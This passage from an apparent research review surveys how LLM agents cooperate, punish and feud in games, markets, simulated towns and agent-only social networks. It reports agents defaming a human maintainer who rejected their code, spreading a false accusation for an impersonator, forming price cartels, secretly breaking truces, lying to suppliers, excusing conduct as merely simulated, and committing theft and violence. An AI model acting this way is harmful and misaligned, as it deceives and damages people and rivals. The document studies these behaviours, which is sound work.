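Part of the problem was that all the models except Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many agents entered the next round with a bad record. A fixed pair can recover from a bad start because each player benefits when the other cooperates again. When partners change, an agent that improves its behaviour benefits a stranger instead. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding is easier to get away with among changing partners, and that a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions.

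The models' written reasoning also differed between the mechanisms. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, identified uncertainty about the other players' intentions in the reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions under reputation. It sometimes identified reciprocity as a reason under repetition, but not under reputation. It almost never identified a wish to outscore the other player under any mechanism, so most of the defection looks like self-interest rather than rivalry.

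The extended records lowered the score, even though an agent needs them to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly. Three rounds of history are also too few to work out everyone's standing reliably, so agents had more to read but still lacked some of the facts they needed.

Oddly, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. This is more simply explained by timing than by a penalty for cooperating, because only first-round partners had no history. By later rounds, the models had met defectors, and a partner that had just cooperated might have defected in the two rounds before. Models clearly responded to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected, but good records seem to have had much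 less effect.

The same pattern may explain why reputation worked less well when agents could expect more rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with basic records, the score was 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, 0.41 at 80 per cent and 0.32 at 90 per cent. The trend was less regular with extended records. Games with these chances last about three, five and ten rounds on average. If models are most generous to partners without a history, short games will look more cooperative because the opening round makes up more of each game.

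### Paying to punish

Defecting against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma punishes the other player but also protects the player's own score, so it doesn't show whether an agent would give anything up to punish. Public goods games with costly punishment test this, because punishing lowers the punisher's own score.

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran 15 rounds with groups of seven agents. In each round, an agent first joined either an institution that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its institution's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven agents share a pool, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it puts in. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens, and each token spent either gave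 another member one token or took away three.

Effective punishment would have taken few tokens. In a pool of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it.

| Players | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier study) | 18.3 | 1.66 | n/a |
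| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone, so its cooperation did not depend on the threat of punishment. Groups of models that relied more on punishment generally earned less. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. That could explain the lower earnings, but groups may also have punished more because cooperation was already failing. Seven players who contributed nothing and punished no one would have earned 40 tokens each. o3-mini's groups averaged less than that, which only punishment can explain, because contributions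 always add tokens.

The experimenters gave the agents new identifiers in every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular punisher. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests for revenge more directly. In human groups, free riders often retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. Among the agents, the amount of punishment an agent received barely predicted how much it gave in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12 depending on the size of the model. Adding punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. The result gives no sign that punishment escalated, though the correlation would miss an agent that took revenge by directing its usual amount of punishment at whoever had punished it.

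Players in large anonymous groups can neither punish one another nor build reputations. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three social dilemmas, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each strategy received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and the groups did badly.

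In the study's public goods game, the pool doubles and is split equally, so a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Conditional cooperation is also less targeted in a large group, because an agent in a group of 64 that withholds its contribution in response to one defector also hurts the 62 other members.

### Gossip among agents

An agent gives up less by gossiping about an offender than by fining it, and gossip can reach agents that did not see the offence. Earlier studies of reputation among language models mostly left gossip out. In a 2024 study, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play the donation game over several generations and found that social norms could emerge. But Zhu and colleagues point out that those agents could get one another's records from a central source and played for a fixed number of rounds, so self-interest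 alone gave them no reason to cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues instead let the recipient broadcast a message about the donor after each encounter, in one of five tones, some harsher than others. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whether to help. Without gossip, agents using DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never cooperated, while those using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 8 per cent of the time and those using GPT-4o mini 36 per cent. Gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models tested. Agents gradually shut out persistent defectors, and they could check false gossip against their own experience. Simple good-or-bad labels did not fully replace the messages.

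This seems more promising than CoopEval's results for reputation. One reason may be that agents receive a judgement through gossip but have to form their own from a list of past moves. The games and prompts also differed, though, so the comparison is loose. Gossip also has a weakness when the recipient is the only witness. If C refuses to help A because A is a known cheat, A writes the report on C, and the community has to decide whether to believe an agent with a bad reputation.

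Agents sometimes gossip without being told to. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and a shared chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools and messaging services. Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After a routine reminder to check their email, both posted summaries of their activity, and Doug warned Mira that Shapira was following the same suspicious pattern with both of them. Mira agreed to stop complying with her file requests.

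This exchange had most of the elements of indirect reciprocity, because Doug's experience changed how Mira said it would treat the same person. But the researchers found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have gone back to complying once the conversation left its context.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether an agent, Ash, would spread a false accusation. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told it that someone named "Haman Harasha" was threatening to harm the owner and all Jews. She instructed Ash to tell all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and others, and tried to post on Moltbook, but its account was suspended. Ash spread the accusation because it took the researcher for its owner, so the case shows how easily an agent can be used to damage someone's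 reputation. It doesn't show whether an agent would defend its own reputation, because nobody had criticised Ash.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An incident in February 2026 comes closer to an agent defending itself, although the agent's target was a person. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside to help newcomers learn.

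The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the incident at the time, reproduces the accompanying comment, which included the line "Judge the code, not the coder." The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later published an apology.

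The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a social experiment and denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. The operator writes that they "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding denials suggest that a "not" is missing. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently and usually answered its questions about comments by telling it to respond without asking. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

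The operator also shared the agent's persona file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down or let humans or AI intimidate it. The file also includes an instruction not to be an asshole, and it contains no instruction to make personal attacks.

It is still uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He cites the speed of the research and writing, and activity records showing that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. These records are consistent with an autonomous agent, but the operator could still have sent a short message telling it to hit back. The operator has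 not published logs of any messages to the agent.

Shambaugh argues that reputation cannot restrain such agents, because nobody can reliably trace them and anyone can edit or copy them. An agent that can return under a new account has less reason to protect the old one, but its attack can still hurt someone who has only one identity.

### What an agent might be defending

An agent might answer criticism because a good reputation will be useful to it later, because its persona is combative, or because people in its training data often do. The evidence only partly distinguishes these explanations.

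If agents care about their reputation because of its future value, they should care more when it will affect later encounters. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved as this predicts, cooperating when reputation could bring later benefits and holding back when it could not. Ordinary chat models often cooperated even when doing so did not benefit them. In CoopEval, a longer expected future did not increase cooperation. All these results concern earning a good reputation by cooperating, and none of the agents faced an accusation that they could rebut.

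Researchers can also look for behaviour that persists after its benefit disappears. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six players contribute to a fund that would avert a catastrophe. When they set the risk to zero, contributing could only cost a player money, yet four of the five models still contributed. Most contributed less when the prompt stated that only their own payoff mattered. An agent that kept defending its reputation just before its account closed permanently would likewise be acting from habit or instruction rather than calculation.

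Imitation of human text is harder to isolate as a cause. It is plausible in MJ Rathbun's case, because the post resembles the complaints that people write when an open-source project turns them away. In the public goods games, however, punished agents did not strike back as people often do. Models may imitate human feuds more readily when they write prose than when they choose numbers. The persona makes imitation even harder to isolate, because an instruction not to stand down may work by steering the model towards text in which people refuse to.

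Changing the persona while keeping the same rejection would at least show whether the persona matters. In MJ Rathbun's case, the persona file fits the behaviour well, but there was only one run, and the operator had been switching between models from several companies. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own persona files. The operator does not know when the line about not standing down entered the file, so the agent may not have had it in context when it wrote the post.

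## Negotiation and price competition between agents

Unlike moves in the prisoner's dilemma, prices and offers vary by degree. A seller whose rival undercuts it can match the new price, go slightly lower or drop to cost. A negotiator can make a smaller concession than last time, make none, or threaten to walk away. Researchers can therefore compare the size of a reprisal with the size of the act that provoked it. But motives are harder to infer in markets, because a seller that is only trying to sell more can still hurt a rival.

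### A short price war

Suppose sellers A and B each pay 10 for a product that 12 customers buy every day. The customers all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both sellers charge 15 until A cuts its price to 14, and then they take turns undercutting each other by 1.

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
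| 2 | 14 | 15 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

A earns 18 more on day two by cutting its price, but over days two and three it earns 48 instead of the 60 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. The price war stops at 11, where A matches B's price because selling at 10 would earn nothing. Each seller now makes 6 a day. If both went back to 15, each would make 30, but a seller that raised its price alone would lose all its customers. To raise prices, the sellers need an agreement, or at least some sign that if one goes first, the other will follow.

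Such a price war can start without hostility. If the rival's price is *m* above cost, matching it earns 6*m* and undercutting it by 1 earns 12(*m* − 1), which is more whenever *m* is above 2.

The gain of the exchange depends on the measure. Each new price is 1 below the rival's, which suggests constant hostility. But A's first cut costs B 30 a day in lost profit, B's reply costs A 48, and the next two cuts cost only 36 and 24. The later losses are smaller because less profit is left to take, a limit that doesn't apply to insults.

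If a seller's cost is 10 and a buyer would pay up to 20, any price in between benefits both. An agent that withholds a concession loses nothing unless the talks collapse, in which case both sides lose the gains from a deal. An agent that threatens to leave also loses nothing if the other side gives in, but it loses the deal if it has to carry out the threat.

### Agents that stopped competing

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents set prices in a market. Each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and the textbook prediction for a single round is that sellers undercut one another until the price reaches cost.

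When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude in round one. One agent noted that everyone paid 10, warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round three, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Collusion can be rational when the game repeats. If *n* sellers share the market at a high price, each earns 1/*n* of the total profit in every round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of it once, but earns nothing afterwards if they respond by dropping to cost. Let δ be how much each round counts relative to the one before. Keeping to the floor then pays when

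1 / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight, so a price floor should be harder to maintain in larger groups. Anthropic does not report results separately for each group size.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication and left the agents only a public board of listings. They matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But matching alone is weak evidence, because sellers that compete fiercely also end up at the same price. How far the shared price was above 10 would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it.

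Anthropic's explanation is that agents in similar situations act alike, so the usual competition between them can disappear. But acting alike does not always help them. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a much longer market simulation. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and handles refund requests. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Customers there almost always choose the cheapest option, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026),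 so a one-cent difference in price can decide who sells anything.

In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The fullest account of the emails comes from Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Each model used a human pseudonym and knew that its rivals were models, but not which ones. It could also write to "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never intervened.

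All three models were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. According to the TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it emailed Sol and accused it of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to management because the move was competitive rather than fraudulent. Opus then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol complained to management about the cut and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

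The table shows why the agreement was so fragile. It assumes that 300 customers always buy at the lowest price and split evenly between sellers that tie.

| Prices | Sol's profit | Opus's profit | Kimi's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $2.15 | $65 | $65 | $65 |
| Only Sol at $2.14 | $192 | $0 | $0 |
| Sol and Opus at $2.14, Kimi at $2.15 | $96 | $96 | $0 |
| All at $2.14 | $64 | $64 | $64 |

Undercutting the agreed price stood to gain Sol $127 while the others kept to it, and to leave Sol only $1 worse off than under the agreement once they had all matched its price. Tit-for-tat is therefore a poor deterrent here. Opus answered a one-cent cut with a one-cent cut, a response-to-provocation ratio of exactly 1. To make cheating unprofitable, the others would have had to threaten a response much larger than the original cut.

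Claude Opus 4.8 made such threats in an earlier round. Andon Labs reports that it often warned other agents of a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. In one message, it told a rival that the rival "would bleed out first", then asked it to restore its prices and promised to hold its own. A harsh reply can therefore be part of a plan to keep prices high. A price war of this kind would count as escalation under the definition used so far, but the pursuit of profit would explain it without any hostile aim.

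Sol also escalated the dispute by filing a complaint that asked for disqualification, a far harsher penalty than a one-cent price cut, over something Sol had done first. Management ignored everyone, so the complaint had no effect, and the simulation does not show whether Opus would have retaliated against a real fine.

Opus 5 broke more agreements than Sol, although Sol broke the best-known one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists eleven truces broken by Opus across all runs, two by the GPT model and one by Kimi. In one case, according to TechFeed, Opus dropped its agreement with Kimi and did not tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi. Opus also began selling stock wholesale without being told to, and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

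### What the scores show

Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 in the July round is its score from running a machine alone, but press reports, such as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), often present it as the result of the three-way Arena contest. TechFeed gives much lower Arena balances, with Sol slightly ahead. For September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists both solo and Arena scores.

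| Round | Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | n/a | about $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

The same confusion can arise with Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports both that the model coordinated prices, raising bottled water to $3, and that its balance averaged just over $8,000. The model earned that balance in solo runs, so price coordination did not contribute to it.

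Every model tested both alone and in the Arena earned less in the Arena. In July, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and still finished with less than two thirds of its solo balance. None of the three September models colluded, and all of them finished with more than the July winner. They were also newer models, so their higher balances don't show that cartels were unprofitable. However, the July agreements did not protect their members from competition.

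Starting cartels did not lead to success in June either. In the five Arena games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed one, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did. GPT-5.5 had already beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in April. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its tactics in that win clean, in a post relayed by Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has an obvious interest in that description, but Andon Labs also says earlier GPT models scored well without misconduct.

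These results do not isolate the effect of aggression. A model that gets low prices from suppliers and keeps its machine stocked can win despite poor tactics against rivals. Each round also had only a handful of games. Still, the results show that an agent could refuse every cartel and do well.

### How conduct changed between versions of Claude

The models also differ in how their developers trained them, and successive versions of Claude behaved very differently in the simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. Fable 5 returned to several of these tactics, including a plan to make a competitor depend on it for stock. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, but Opus 5.5 considered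 collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Opus 4.8 behaved better but got worse results. It lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena, sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In a post listed on Backlist, one of Andon's founders attributed part of this to weak robustness against adversarial agents, and wrote that the explanation for the decline is in the model's system card (Anthropic's published report on its testing and safety).

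Training an agent to be less ruthless does not have to make it easier to cheat, though this might suggest otherwise. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score on the leaderboard, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Some of Opus 4.8's problems also had little to do with its rivals. It often left its machine nearly empty, and it did better with less reasoning effort, possibly because it then had to compress its memory less often.

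The reasons that models gave for behaving well changed too. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected collusion on grounds of integrity. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so because of the consequences, such as a penalty built into the simulation. An agent with that motive could behave worse once it concluded that nobody would punish it. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, and Fable 5's was inconsistent even within a single run. It first ruled out price-fixing as illegal and unethical, and later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

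Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it, and then justify what they do. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but comparing released versions of a model cannot establish it, because those versions differ in many ways besides their training for business tasks. A proper test would train the same model with and without those tasks. The smaller training experiments by Piche and colleagues and by El and Zou, described earlier, give the hypothesis some support.

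How often a model colludes also depends on how much it talks to its rivals. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. After adjusting for this difference in volume, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

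General safety tests may not predict any of this. TechFeed notes that when Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon published its July findings five days later. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic used a standard auditing environment, while Andon had models compete for money over a year. Claude models often recognised that the vending business was a simulation, and some used this to excuse their conduct. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, replies that nobody has shown that models reliably distinguish simulations from real work.

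### Warmth, pressure and false quotes

Agents in bargaining experiments need their partner, whereas agents facing a rival would be better off without it. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) introduced an early example, NegotiationArena, in which agents divided resources, traded them, and haggled over the price of goods. An agent that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by about 20 per cent against a standard GPT-4, so an agent could gain just by changing its manner, without being aggressive. The models in that study are now far out of date.

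Researchers at MIT later ran a much larger competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025). People from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then met in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures of success. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value.

These findings are compatible, because an agent's average result depends on how often it reaches a deal as well as on its share of each deal. Suppose a deal creates 10 points. A forceful agent that wins 7 points per deal but reaches a deal in 60 per cent of its negotiations averages 4.2 points, while a warm agent that wins 5 and reaches a deal in 95 per cent averages 4.75. The forceful agent would have to reach a deal in more than about 68 per cent of its negotiations to average more than the warm one.

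The association in the competition may not be causal, because the people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. An agent's success also doesn't show whether its partner answered pressure with pressure. An agent can be both warm and dominant. In the jersey disputes described earlier, Claude used angry language while making conciliatory moves, so tone can be a poor guide to how hard an agent is bargaining.

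In Vending-Bench, several models lied to suppliers to try to get lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

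Lying worked in that case, and the supplier did not retaliate because it had no way of knowing about the lie. Such deception may therefore cause fewer feuds than open pressure, at least until someone discovers it. It could also go unpunished more easily in a simulation than in a real market, where suppliers might share information.

### Serving oneself and harming a rival

Almost everything that agents did to one another in the Arena could plausibly have been profitable. Sol undercut the floor to win customers, and Opus matched the new price to win some back. Opus's wholesale discounts would have limited price competition, and its silence towards Kimi prolonged an advantage. Even Sol lost nothing by complaining, and its complaint would have removed a competitor if management had acted. Petersson made the related point in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that an ordinary business objective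 can make unacceptable strategies attractive, without any instruction to misbehave.

Rivalry in the strict sense requires an agent to accept a loss. In the price war above, both sellers end up charging 11 and earning 6 a day. If A then dropped its price to 9, it would lose 12 a day and B would earn nothing, so A would be giving up 18 to deprive B of 6. That could still be a business strategy if A expected B to close down or be more cautious in future. The betrayed Gemini agent in Yao and colleagues' production game did something similar on a small scale.

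The last day of the simulated year would give a cleaner test, because a loss on that day cannot deter anyone or drive a rival out in time to matter. An agent that sold below cost that day would be losing money only to hurt its competitors. The instructions would have to make the agent's goal clear. Andon Labs says the aim of Vending-Bench is to maximise one's own balance, whereas Сизов says it is to earn more than the other models. Under the second goal, an agent could sell at a loss to reduce a rival's balance and still be following its instructions.

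## Conflict in simulated towns and agent-only social networks

Agents in simulated towns and social networks have goals and likely rivals that are less clear from the start than those of agents in a market. They choose whom to approach, may have no score to maximise, and act in front of others who can join in. Researchers can therefore look for quarrels that they did not set up, and for contagion, the spread of hostile behaviour to agents that had no part in the first exchange.

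### From a polite village to attacks over food

The best-known simulated town is Smallville, from the 2023 paper *Generative Agents*. Park, O'Brien and colleagues put 25 agents there for two simulated days. Each agent recorded its observations in plain sentences in a memory stream. In a step called reflection, the model drew broader conclusions from recent memories, such as what a neighbour cared about. The model also planned a schedule for the day, which the agent could revise when something happened.

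A memory stream soon outgrows the context, so the software retrieved only the memories that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. It measured recency from when the agent last retrieved a memory, not from when the event happened. In principle, this design could prolong a feud. An insult would rate as important and become relevant whenever the two agents met, and retrieving it at each meeting would make it recent again. Reflection could then turn a few such memories into a settled belief that the other agent was hostile.

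The villagers spread the news of a Valentine's Day party, and some of them attended, but they did not feud. Park and colleagues remarked that their agents were too polite and cooperative, and suspected that this came from training the model to follow instructions. The party's host rarely refused other agents' suggestions, even when they did not suit her, and her interests gradually shifted towards theirs.

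Smallville also gave its agents little to fight over. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a world where they died if they ran out of energy. Agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. They shared when food was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the attack rate of the strongest models rose above 80 per cent. Killing another agent yielded resources, so these attacks show agents harming others to survive rather than out of rivalry or retaliation.

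### Crime in Emergence World

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a 2026 simulation of a town like Smallville in which agents also had to survive. The town had more than 40 locations and ten agents, with roles such as scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist. The agents steadily lost energy and had to act to regain it. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and agents could pass proposals with 70 per cent of the vote. Each agent kept a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. The company ran five versions of this world for about 15 days, changing only the underlying model.

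| Model | Recorded crimes | Fate of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | World ended after about four days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven dead |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |

The totals exaggerate some differences because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's agents committed about 46 crimes a day before their world ended, and Gemini's committed about as many per day over the full run. GPT-5 mini's low total does not count much in its favour, because its agents died after failing to do what survival required. Claude's agents cast 98 per cent of their 332 votes in favour of the proposal, and the same agreeableness that Park and colleagues noticed may partly explain their peaceful record.

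These figures all come from one run per world. Emergence AI ran each version several times and chose a representative run. It said the numbers varied between runs but the overall pattern did not. Without the range of results, readers can't tell whether a gap like the one between 352 and 683 would appear in other runs.

The town's tools for social interaction included punching, intimidation and arson alongside hugging and waving. A model that tries out its tools will therefore commit crimes without having quarrelled with anyone. A crime count still measures rule-breaking, but it does not show who harmed whom or why. The count rises by ten whether one agent robs ten neighbours or two agents punch each other five times each. To detect retaliation, researchers would have to compare how often agent A harms agent B shortly after B has harmed A with how often A harms B at other times. The simulation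 records every interaction, so this comparison should be possible.

Claude agents committed no crimes in an all-Claude world, but in the mixed world they resorted to intimidation and theft. Emergence AI suggests that they learned these norms from their peers in order to compete or survive. Retaliation could also explain the change, because a Claude agent in an all-Claude world never meets a thief to retaliate against. So could need, if thefts left the Claude agents short of energy. An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by adding scripted thieves that robbed only half of the Claude agents. If the other half also began to steal after watching the thefts, learning from peers would be the more likely explanation.

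Emergence AI also concludes from the mixed world that a variety of models may restrain runaway escalation. But crime there levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, leaving only three that could commit crimes. The company does not present any of these findings as causal claims about the models.

### How hostile is Moltbook?

Moltbook is far larger than any simulated town, and nobody controls the conditions. It opened in late January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit, where only agents may post, comment and vote. Its communities are called submolts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how a typical agent takes part. Its owner runs it on OpenClaw, the framework behind MJ Rathbun, and installs Moltbook as an add-on. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. This "heartbeat" ran every four hours at first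 and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

Estimates of hostility differ enormously between studies, which used different samples and measured different things. *MoltNet* covers 148,335 agents, about 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments from the first month. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) classified the emotions in about 232,000 posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) sorted posts and comments up to early May into negative, neutral and positive. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for toxic language and disagreement.

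| What the classifier looked for | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that argue against the message they answer | 0.01% | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Posts with anger as the leading emotion | 0.03% | Brach and colleagues |
| Posts and comments with insults, harassment or hate speech | 3.1% | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Comments under peaceful posts that attack another agent | 3.6% | *MoltNet* |
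| Comments with negative sentiment | 19.6% | Ben chaabane and colleagues |

Most of the spread comes from differences in definition. A complaint about a broken tool is negative without being hostile, and an agent can insult another without making an argument. *MoltNet*'s measure comes closest to capturing conflict between agents, because it requires open antagonism towards another agent. By that measure, agents' posts contained about as much conflict as people's posts on Reddit, but their comments contained much less. Brach and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of anger may reflect the training that makes models polite.

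### Does a hostile post make its thread hostile?

Conflict on Moltbook clustered in particular threads, a pattern *MoltNet* describes as contagion. Agents attacked one another in 3.6 per cent of comments under peaceful posts and 13.7 per cent of comments under hostile ones. After a hostile first comment, 25.9 per cent of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1 per cent after a non-hostile one.

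But some subjects attract hostility from everyone who discusses them. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 35.6 per cent of political posts and comments as toxic, more than ten times the overall rate. Suppose that in one thread out of five, the subject gives every post and comment a 17 per cent chance of being hostile. In all other threads the chance is 1 per cent, and no post or comment influences any other. Comments would then be hostile 14 per cent of the time under hostile posts and 4 per cent of the time under peaceful ones, which almost exactly matches *MoltNet*'s figures for posts.

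Accounts that are hostile everywhere could also contribute. Ten accounts wrote 20.5 per cent of the material that Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Only 29.8 per cent of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts, which the researchers take as a sign that commenters bring the toxicity with them. But toxic material made up about 3 per cent of the total, so 29.8 per cent is probably well above what chance would produce. The figure is compatible with habitually hostile accounts, heated subjects and contagion all at once.

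Ben Chaabane and colleagues tested whether the tone of a reply is linked to the tone of the message it answers by comparing the real replies with randomly shuffled ones. Replies to negative content were negative 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent after shuffling, and positive 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent. The neutral share was almost the same, at 53.4 per cent for real replies and 53.7 per cent for shuffled ones, so neutrality is just the platform's usual tone. The researchers emphasise the 53.4 per cent figure and conclude that agents neutralise negativity, but the figure doesn't support that conclusion because it is no higher than the shuffled one.

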